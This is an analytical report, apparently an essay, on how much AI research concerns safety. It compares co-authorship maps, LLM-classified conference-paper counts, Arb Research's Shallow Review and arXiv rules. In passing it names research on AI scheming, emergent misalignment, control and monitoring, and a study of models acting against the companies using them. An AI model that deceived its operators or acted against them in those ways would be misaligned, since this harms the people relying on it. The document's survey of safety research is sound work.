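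Even an established agenda can be split between clusters. Toner and Acharya kept two interpretability clusters and rejected five others they had shortlisted, because only 12% to 28% of the papers in those five were relevant. Multiplying each cluster's size by its share of relevant papers, as before, gives about 530 interpretability papers in the rejected clusters, or 11% of the total across all seven. One rejected cluster covered language processing, including research on how neural networks represent language. Interpretability researchers now do much of their work on language models, so a map of today's research that left out such a cluster could miss a lot more than 11% of interpretability papers.

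### Who writes with whom

On a co-authorship map, each point is a researcher, and a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used one to test whether AI safety researchers form a separate community from researchers in AI ethics, which covers subjects such as bias and accountability. They preferred co-authorship to citations because it shows collaboration directly.

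Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check each title and abstract and keep the papers mainly about safety or ethics, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They added the language model after a test on 225 papers found that the keywords had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The rates across all the conferences must be far lower, since only 12% of papers matched any keyword.

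They then used the keywords again to sort the remaining papers. Those with only safety terms counted as safety (2,874 papers), those with only ethics terms as ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. "Testing" and "validation" are both on the safety list, so a fairness paper that mentions testing counts as mixed.

The author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community, and describe the two fields as deeply insular.

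The 83.1% is less striking than it looks because the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards both their labels, which makes the labels more likely to match. Suppose two people write one paper together and one each separately, and a coin toss decides each paper's field. If a coin toss also decides the label of anyone with one paper in each field, the two will have the same label 62.5% of the time rather than 50%.

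Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the authors' labels at random, and found that the real figure was significantly higher. But co-authors' labels are similar partly because they are based on shared papers, and shuffling the authors' labels removes that similarity too. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared papers from a real preference for one's own field. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out each author's label again.

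Their other measures show a smaller divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were thus less likely to be within five links of each other than of safety researchers, which suggests a loosely connected ethics community as much as a barrier between the two fields.

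Roytburg and Miller also found that links between the communities depended on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division between the fields.

Researchers who seldom write together may still study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields studied, including poor interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Ethics researchers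 mostly wanted explanations that people affected by a decision could use, while safety researchers wanted to monitor and control models.

They also found that the wording of the two sets of papers had become more similar over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They caution that some of the recent convergence may come from researchers using AI tools that make scientific writing more uniform. This uniformity could also affect the Map of Science, because ETO now uses the same kind of text comparison to group papers.

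## Counts from machine-learning conferences

Conference papers are easier to count than the whole literature because each conference publishes a list of the papers it accepts. Two studies from 2026, the AI Safety Research Tracker and *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify every paper at the leading machine-learning conferences. The Tracker is the public dataset behind the 8.3% figure. Silva wrote *Whose Safety?* with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute.

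### How the two studies counted

The Tracker's developers collected all 55,794 papers from ICLR and ICML for 2019 to 2026 and from NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, for 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. Each of these also received one of 17 agenda labels and a score for how central safety was to the paper.

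Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. These were the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They had 69,290 papers with usable abstracts, and classified them in two stages:

1. **Screening.** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted every paper into four classes. The prompt told it to keep a paper as safety or ethics when unsure, because the second stage could remove a paper but couldn't bring one back. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.
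2. **Confirmation.** A variant of the same model reread these papers with a much longer prompt. It judged whether safety (or ethics) was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal, and the study dropped the side notes. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Screening first cut the cost by about 81% compared with using the long prompt on every paper.

| Year | Safety papers in the Tracker | Share | Safety papers in Silva and Oduro | Share |
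|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022* | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The row with an asterisk is calculated from the studies' other figures.

In both studies, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. This jump does not show up in counts of the wider category of "responsible AI" papers, which rose only 29% at leading conferences over the same period, from 992 to 1,278, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*.

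The Tracker's 2026 figure of 8.3% doesn't include NeurIPS, which is scheduled to start in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026). If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025 and 6.1% of them are about safety, the same as the Tracker's overall share for 2025, the full-year share would be about 7.7%. If 10% are about safety, it would be about 8.9%. So the figure is unlikely to change much.

### How far the two counts confirm each other

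The close match between the two studies' yearly shares is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the studies mostly made the same measurement. Their paper counts for the three conferences they share are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and those conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus.

The four classes also have almost the same names in both studies, and all 17 of the Tracker's agendas appear among Silva and Oduro's 19, including unusual ones such as AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally). Silva and Oduro adapted their list from published research agendas, which may explain some of the overlap. Both studies used DeepSeek's Flash models, which may make the same mistakes in both counts.

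Silva and Oduro's own checks are more informative. They compared DeepSeek with Gemma 4 on samples of 400 papers for the screen and 454 for the confirmation stage. Agreement between the two models was high on the screen (a kappa of 0.89) but much lower on the test of centrality (0.46). Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted than kappa when most papers get the same label, is 0.79 for the centrality test.

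When the models disagreed about centrality, Gemma was nearly always the one that would have kept the paper. DeepSeek confirmed 77% of the screened papers, and the published agreement of 85% and kappa of 0.46 are possible only if Gemma confirmed about 90%. The researcher who reviewed the disagreements usually sided with DeepSeek, so the stricter model was probably closer to the study's definition. In the earlier screen, the same researcher sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 disagreements. All 18 were papers that DeepSeek had wrongly kept, such as ones about bias in the statistical sense, which the second stage is meant to remove.

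The centrality test affects the growth rate more than Silva and Oduro suggest. They report that the screened share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share every year, and conclude that the trend doesn't depend on the screen. That holds for the rise in percentage points, but not for growth as a multiple. The confirmed share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, or thirteenfold, while the screened share rose from roughly 2% to 8%, or fourfold. The multiple therefore depends on the centrality label, which the two models agreed on least.

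The Tracker's developers publish the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can check individual labels, but they don't give precision or recall with their results. In 2019, the model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate that year was 0.3%. At the same rate, at most about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The real number could be higher, because far more papers now study language models and so resemble safety research. Even so, this limit is much tighter than the one implied by the scores for ETO's classifier.

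### Counts for each agenda

The two studies agree much less about the size of individual agendas than about the total.

| Agenda | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
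| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
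| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 (0.6%) |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

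Part of the difference comes from the years each count covers. Papers from 2026 make up 43% of the Tracker's safety total, and Silva and Oduro's count includes none. This probably explains much of the gap in scheming and deception, a topic few people worked on before 2024.

The choice of conferences also affects the counts. Silva and Oduro include three conferences on language processing, where researchers often test what language models can be made to say. Including them would raise the count for red-teaming.

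But the largest difference between the two lists probably comes from where they draw the line between red-teaming and adversarial robustness. Silva and Oduro have far more red-teaming papers than the Tracker and far fewer on adversarial robustness. Together, the two agendas make up 25.1% of the Tracker's safety papers and 25.2% of theirs. A paper that presents a new way to trick a language model into giving harmful answers fits either label. The totals are this close partly by luck, since the corpora differ, but a funder who looked at only one of the labels would get a very different picture from each study.

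The studies disagree about the field's history. According to the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest agenda from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and monitoring together made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. Their rules classify robustness research as safety if it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models, and much of the robustness research in 2020 was on vision. They also count interpretability research as safety even when it uses toy models, provided it gives general insight into how models work.

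Silva and Oduro also had Gemma assign agendas, but they report agreement only for broad groups of agendas (85%, with a kappa of 0.83). Red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same group, as are control, scheming and deception, model organisms, dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards. Their test therefore can't show whether the models agreed when choosing between agendas in the same group.

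Misclassified papers can distort the counts most for the smallest agendas. Each paper counts under only one main agenda, so a paper on using a weak model to watch a stronger one for sabotage could go under control, monitoring, safeguards or scalable oversight. The Tracker lists 416 papers under monitoring, safeguards and scalable oversight combined. If 5% of them were really control papers, the count for control would rise from 9 to about 30. That would still be only 1.3% of safety papers, so control is probably a small agenda at these conferences, but the order of the small agendas means very little.

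A small agenda's share of papers can also fall even when its output does not. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and say it almost disappeared. Those shares correspond to 6 papers in 2020 and 7 or 8 in 2025. The agenda published about as much as before, while the rest of the field grew much faster.

### Whose harms count as safety

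Silva and Oduro set out to challenge how AI safety is defined, not to measure neglected agendas. They argue that the usual definition, which centres on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, wealthy man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, AI safety can't protect everyone, as it claims to, while it leaves harm to Black people to another field.

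Their main evidence is that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their own rules, which usually put research on social bias in the ethics class. Their check of the abstracts of 254 papers focused on race is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those classes. Only 3 of the abstracts described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the other papers found that safety measures themselves, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English.

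They also point out that few of the field's papers address its most prominent worries. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The Tracker has 101 in the same four categories, or 4.3%. Both counts leave out papers on these dangers that went under another label, such as a paper on red-teaming a model for biological weapons advice.

A broader definition of safety would change these numbers a great deal. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

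### Which organisations the papers come from

The Tracker's developers also searched the full text of the safety papers for the names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a real link to at least one name on the list.

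In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) were linked to a listed AI safety organisation. The developers describe this share as slightly shrinking, but their totals imply that it was about a third for all earlier years combined, so it has roughly halved. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The list may also lack some newer organisations. Still, most safety papers at these conferences now seem to come from people outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety.

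The ranking of organisations depends on how the developers gave credit:

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (a mentoring programme for new safety researchers) | 48 | not reported |
| Mila (an AI institute in Montreal) | 46 | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | not reported | 74 |
| Anthropic | not reported | 51 |

The model credited a company with a paper only if the company's own researchers led it, so one DeepMind author among several from universities wasn't enough. It credited training programmes even if they appeared only in the acknowledgements. The developers say it also credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. So the first column can't show that Mila does more safety research than DeepMind.

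Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next largest philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Companies pay their own researchers and seldom acknowledge themselves as funders, so these figures are a poor measure of company spending.

### Why the shares are higher than ETO's

The conference studies define safety more narrowly than ETO does, yet their latest shares, 6.4% and 8.3%, are two to three times the roughly 3% in ETO's latest data. Most of the gap comes from the years covered. These higher shares are from 2025 and 2026, which ETO hasn't covered yet. From 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's latest edition, 585 of the Tracker's 31,566 papers (1.9%) are about safety, so over the same years the narrower definition gives the smaller share.

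Safety's share of research also depends on which papers are in the denominator. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in a year, including 1,000 on safety, and 5,000 of the 100,000 appear at top conferences, including 300 on safety. Safety then makes up 1% of all AI papers but 6% of top-conference papers. ETO's denominator includes a huge number of papers that apply AI to other fields, such as medicine, and top conferences accept relatively few of these.

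A rough calculation shows that this happens in the real data. ETO counts research on unfair bias as safety, so it would count most of Silva and Oduro's 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination. Adding all of these to the 2,182 safety papers gives 5.7% of their corpus. Without 2025, the figure would be about 4.4%, if fairness papers are spread across the years like other ethics papers. That is well above ETO's 3%, and it leaves out the reliability class, much of which ETO would also count. Some of the difference arises because three of the ten conferences specialise in ethics.

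Conference papers are the better denominator for measuring how much attention safety gets from the people developing new AI methods, but measuring safety's place in AI research worldwide requires a corpus more like ETO's.

### What peer review adds and removes

Counting only accepted papers excludes a lot of weak work, which is an advantage now that language models can write papers. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged every passage in 28% of the 969 submissions to the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, compared with only 1% of accepted papers at ICLR 2026. Position papers are arguments, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a count of submissions would include much more machine-written text.

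According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. If reviewers accept safety papers as often as others, safety's share of accepted papers is the same as its share of submissions. But if 8% of submissions were about safety, and reviewers accepted 20% of those and 25% of the rest, safety's share of accepted papers would be 6.5%. Neither study measured acceptance rates for safety papers, so the size and direction of any difference between the two shares are unknown.

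Review also takes time, and authors often resubmit rejected papers to a later conference. When a field is growing fast, this delay makes it look smaller than it is. The Tracker's share rose by 2.2 points between 2025 and 2026, so a six-month delay would make the share look about one point too low.

Reviewers at these conferences also seem to prefer results that can be measured. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. Agendas that mainly produce arguments or definitions have few papers in either study, and the counts alone can't show whether few people work on them or reviewers reject their papers.

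Conference rules have a similar effect. Silva and Oduro counted only main tracks, so they left out position papers at NeurIPS, which reviews them in a separate track. They also left out the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, although building a benchmark is a common way to contribute to dangerous-capability evaluations. Both studies exclude workshops, smaller meetings held alongside a conference where researchers often present early results. NeurIPS (2026) has accepted 102 workshops for this year, and a new agenda may spend a year or two in workshops before it has many papers in the main track.

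Peer review only partly explains the preference for measurable work. Arb Research included blog posts and tried to cover early-stage ideas in its broad 2025 survey of safety research, but it admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about.

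## Work published as preprints and forum posts

Many safety researchers never submit their work to a conference, and instead post it on arXiv or on a forum such as LessWrong or its companion site for technical alignment research, the Alignment Forum. The Tracker's developers acknowledge in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* that this work is a large part of the field and that their count misses it. They describe the count as a picture of how safety is entering mainstream machine learning, not of the whole safety field.

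### Why some agendas publish outside conferences

Conference review can delay a paper by months, while a preprint appears within days and a forum post immediately. The delay matters most when a topic is new. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 outputs from about a year on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in general. Several of them build on the paper that named the effect, and most of those follow-ups would not exist yet if each team had waited for a conference to publish the previous team's result.

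Some work has no obvious venue. A paper on how an AI system should reason about copies of itself may contain too little machine learning for a machine-learning conference and too much for a philosophy journal. Progress reports and negative results are also hard to place. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts, performed poorly on practical tasks, and decided to give them lower priority. This finding mattered to anyone planning to use the tool, but the team announced it in a progress update.

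Conference reviewers also seem to prefer measurable results, so researchers who do conceptual work may expect a rejection and not submit it. Even a count of rejected papers would leave out this work.

Some researchers can reach all the readers they want on the Alignment Forum. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. That figure is probably too high for the whole field now that most safety papers at conferences come from people outside the established safety organisations, but it may still be about right for agendas such as agent foundations.

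### Two early counts

In 2020, Riedel and Deibel built one of the first databases to include preprints and forum posts, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It collects research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, and was intended to help donors compare organisations. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about TAI had motivated it, and left it out if its authors would probably have written it anyway. This rule excludes most papers on adversarial examples but keeps papers on decision theory for AI, which a classifier based on familiar safety vocabulary would tend to miss. Applying the rule requires guessing why people wrote each paper, which Riedel and Deibel admit is subjective.

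"TAI Safety Bibliographic Database" (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) was meant to be complete only for formal publications from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, which make up about 360 items. It also contains about 570 other items, including some older papers and some blog posts, but only posts that had become well known in the community. The main analysis leaves out blog posts because the database covers them too haphazardly.

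That decision changed the direction of the trend. The table shows their counts of technical safety research in two consecutive years, with the last column calculated from the others.

| What the count includes | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from any organisation | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Web content such as blog posts as well | 125 | 161 | +29% |

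Riedel and Deibel considered three explanations for the fall in formal papers, namely the pandemic, delays in finding recent papers and a move from papers to posts, but found none of them convincing. The rise in the last row could mean that researchers had started writing posts instead of papers, or only that Riedel and Deibel had collected more posts from 2020.

They also dated a preprint to the year it first appeared, then moved it to the year of publication once a journal or conference had published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available from at least 2017 but counted towards 2020. A research agenda whose preprints take years to reach a journal will therefore seem more active recently, and less active in the past, than it was. ETO avoids this by using the earliest date on any record of a paper.

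Two years later, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected a much wider range of material for *Understanding AI alignment research*, including arXiv papers, Alignment Forum posts, 372 manuscripts that were not on arXiv, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 582 wiki entries and 23 books. They found that the items varied so much in form and quality that they analysed only the arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts.

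They also collected 28,259 posts from LessWrong, but only as a baseline to compare the research with. Some of those posts were probably research. If 5% were, the baseline contained about 1,400 research posts.

They found rapid growth on the Alignment Forum and, to their surprise, a recent fall on arXiv. Their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, explains that the fall was spurious and that they corrected the published dataset. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall they found, but it may have had a similar cause, since they suspected they were missing papers from 2020.

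### The Shallow Review of 2025

Arb Research's third annual review is the most detailed recent count of both papers and posts. It covers technical work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 that is meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. It leaves out policy, strategy and misuse, so it can't be used to rank governance research.

According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the team searched:

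- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract;
- every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers;
- every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post filed under "AI";
- four other people's collections of links, a year of Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages.

The team collected about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered out irrelevant ones and suggested an agenda for each of the rest, but it made systematic omissions, so the team loosened the filter, manually reviewed everything that passed and sorted the links again. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent roughly two hours on each entry. They also asked people working on some of the agendas what the team had missed, and sent the draft for comment to 10 friends in the field and then to 50 technical researchers.

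The result has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributes the increase both to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have raised the count from 300 to only about 360, so the more thorough search accounts for most of the increase.

Even 800 is far from complete. The Tracker found 744 safety papers in 2025 at three conferences alone, and a full list of a year's conference papers, other preprints and forum posts would be much longer. The review probably covers agendas run by well-known safety researchers better than agendas pursued mostly by university groups that the team didn't know. The team searched for every paper by the 120 researchers on its list, whatever words the paper used, but could find other researchers' papers only if they contained one of three phrases or turned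 up in another source.

A 2026 edition is unlikely before December if the team keeps to the same schedule. In reply to a comment, a team member wrote that they were thinking of replacing the annual review with one that updates in real time.

### Which agendas change rank

The review gives the number of outputs listed under each agenda, which total 772 across 74 agendas, plus 54 listed under individual companies. The table compares six agendas in the review and the Tracker. The review's categories are narrower, so some rows combine several of them. The row for dangerous-capability evaluations includes the review's entries for capability, autonomy, weapons and self-replication tests, and the row for scheming includes its entries for deception and sandbagging tests. The interpretability row covers its whole "white-box" section. The review's totals, shares and ranks are calculated from its counts.

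| Agenda | Share of conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | Rank among the six | Outputs in the review | Share of the review's 772 | Rank among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 1 | 202 | 26.2% | 1 |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% | 2 | 57 | 7.4% | 2 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% | 3 | 56 | 7.3% | 3 |
| Scheming and deception | 1.5% | 4 | 29 | 3.8% | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 1.2% | 5 | 10 | 1.3% | 6 |
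| Control | 0.4% | 6 | 22 | 2.8% | 5 |

Agendas rank in nearly the same order in the review as at conferences, but their shares differ. Control's share is about seven times as large in the review as at conferences, the share for dangerous-capability evaluations is about three times as large, and red-teaming's share is 40% smaller. Interpretability has nearly the same share in both, which is consistent with many conferences accepting interpretability papers.

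Part of control's gain comes from the years covered. The agenda dates from the end of 2023, so most years in the Tracker have no control papers. But even if all nine of the Tracker's control papers came from 2025 and 2026, they would make up only 0.5% of safety papers in those two years. The review's control list is also broad, with at least five entries about safety cases in general (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). If half of the list didn't belong, control's share would still be 1.4%. So control research is much more visible in preprints and posts than at conferences, though some of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly the review covers control's best-known researchers.

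The result for agent foundations depends on what the name includes. The review lists 10 outputs under "agent foundations", which is one of nine agendas in its theory section. The section has 65 outputs in total. The other agendas include natural abstractions (how different minds come to share concepts) and tiling agents (whether a system that modifies itself keeps its goals). The Tracker has no separate category for theory, so it would probably have put at least some of this work under agent foundations. If 23 of the 65 outputs count as agent foundations, it overtakes control. If 58 do, it overtakes red-teaming and ranks second, up from fifth at conferences. If all 65 do, its share would be 8.4%, also about seven times its share at conferences.

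Control and agent foundations therefore gain the most when counts include forum posts and preprints, but only control's gain holds under every reasonable way of matching the categories.

### What one post is worth

Forum posts vary more than conference papers in how much research they represent, because conferences impose a page limit and a minimum standard. A post can be an afternoon's note or a summary of a year's work. Riedel and Deibel thought a typical post represented less research than a typical paper, which made their own rising total hard to interpret.

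*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 outputs under capability evaluations, and its website labels them all "papers". They include RCT-style studies and benchmarks that took teams many months, but also a post arguing that one curve fits a dataset worse than another, and a call for grant applications from Open Philanthropy. Someone who copied the number from the website without opening the list would count a funding announcement as research.

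The same result can also be counted more than once. That list includes *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review, twice. One entry gives the first author's forum username and the other gives a full name, so they are probably the forum post and the paper. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models would act against the companies using them, appears in the review once under Anthropic, once under scheming and twice under red-teaming. Arb Research deliberately allows work to belong to more than one agenda, but the two entries under red-teaming look like a mistake. Repeats may also explain why the methods page puts the number of links included at about 700, while the review elsewhere puts it at about 800.

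Software could remove many of the exact duplicates. Matching a post to its paper is harder, because authors often give the two different titles, and a post usually has no abstract, formal reference list or DOI. ETO's rule for merging records would rarely join them.

The rule an analyst uses for counting preprints and forum posts can make an agenda's count several times larger or smaller. Suppose a control team writes four papers, posts a summary of each on the Alignment Forum, and also posts six short notes. The team has 14 outputs if everything counts, 10 if each summary is merged with its paper, and 4 if only papers count. A theorist who spends the same year on one long post has one output under the first two rules and none under the third.

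Someone then has to decide which posts are research. Arb Research kept about a quarter of its 3,300 candidates. If its editors had accepted another 5% of the candidates, the review would have gained about 165 links, or 20%, which matches their estimate of the field's annual growth. The editors warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance. They don't estimate how consistently team members applied the threshold. Since they divided the agendas among themselves, a strict editor and a lenient one could make two agendas of equal size appear to differ.

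### Titles that didn't exist

A comment under the review, apparently from someone at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that all three outputs listed in the section on the company's "neglected approaches" agenda had titles that matched no real paper or post. The links led to real work with different titles. The section also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder where the link should have been. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles, and listed three papers the company had actually published.

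The links were real, so the count of three outputs for that agenda may still have been right. The error matters more to anyone who reuses the list. For example, an analyst who ran a classifier on the review's titles would be classifying text that no researcher wrote.

Other entries have similar problems. The review credits *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper on preventing bad behaviour by asking for it during training, to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one section and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. It also gives two different lead authors for a paper on unsupervised elicitation. Anyone using the review to count papers per researcher or organisation would get some of the counts wrong.

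When another reader asked how much AI had helped to write the review, the team replied that they had written it entirely themselves and pointed to their notes on how they had used language models. According to those notes, they used models to extract details from the links and to format the final version, and either step could have introduced false titles. The team didn't address the titles in their reply.

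### What arXiv accepts

A count of preprints depends on what arXiv lets people post. Its volunteer moderators reject some submissions, and nobody outside arXiv can see which. Under a restriction arXiv announced on 31 October 2025, people can post computer science reviews and position papers there only after peer review, so some will enter the counts months late and others never will.

Elazar and Antoniak estimated how much each part of computer science would lose under the rule. They used a language model, Gemma 2, to label papers as reviews or not from their titles and abstracts, and counted position papers as reviews because the rule covers both. The model reached an F1 score of 92% on 140 papers they had labelled by hand.

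| arXiv category | Share of papers that are reviews |
|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% |
| Cryptography and Security | 15.2% |
| Computation and Language | 9.4% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% |

Suppose researchers on one agenda post 100 papers a year in Machine Learning, and researchers on another post 100 in Computers and Society. Suppose also that reviews make up the same share of each agenda's papers as of its category's. If none of the reviews passes peer review, the first agenda's count falls to about 94 and the second's to about 51. The second agenda now looks neglected, though researchers on both did as much work as before. Governance research and broad arguments about risk are more likely than interpretability experiments to be in the second agenda's position.

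Elazar and Antoniak also matched the papers to topics in OpenAlex. "Safety Research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7%. OpenAlex assigns topics automatically, and this one isn't specific to AI, so the figure can't be applied directly to AI safety papers, but it suggests that people who write about safety write a lot of reviews.

The restriction can also lower safety's share of AI papers. Suppose arXiv receives 100,000 AI papers in a year, and 3,000 of them are about safety. Suppose also that reviews and position papers make up 8% of all the AI papers but 30% of the safety papers. If arXiv rejected every review and position paper, 2,100 safety papers would remain among 92,000 AI papers, and safety's share would fall from 3% to 2.3%.

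Authors may also rewrite their abstracts to get past arXiv's filter. Elazar and Antoniak learned from a contact at arXiv that the first filter checks only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator decides on the papers it flags. An author whose paper is part argument and part experiment now has a reason to describe only the experiment in the abstract. Counts based on classifying abstracts would then overstate empirical work and understate conceptual work.

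The restriction began only a month before the 2025 review's period ended, so it can have had little effect on that edition's counts. An edition for the year to November 2026 would fall entirely under the new rule. If it counted fewer conceptual preprints, the drop would be hard to interpret unless the forum posts were counted separately.

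## How AI companies' publishing habits affect the comparison

Academic careers depend on publications, so university researchers try to publish most of what they finish. Companies can keep a result to themselves, release it months later or post it only on their own websites. These habits vary by company, so a paper count can make a safety team look larger or smaller than it is.

### Safety papers from three companies

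Delaney, Guest and Williams wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) to show funders which kinds of safety research the leading companies were already doing. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their figures are now more than two years old, but no newer study has both sorted the companies' papers in the same way and drawn as much detailed criticism.

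They read the posts on the three companies' websites and used a program to search arXiv for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept papers that could help make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that fitted best.

The first version had 61 papers. IAPS later said that a coding issue had left out relevant papers, and the corrected version, finalised on 25 September 2024, had 80.

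| Category | First version | Corrected version | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements) | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods, including agent foundations) | 2 | 2 | 3% |
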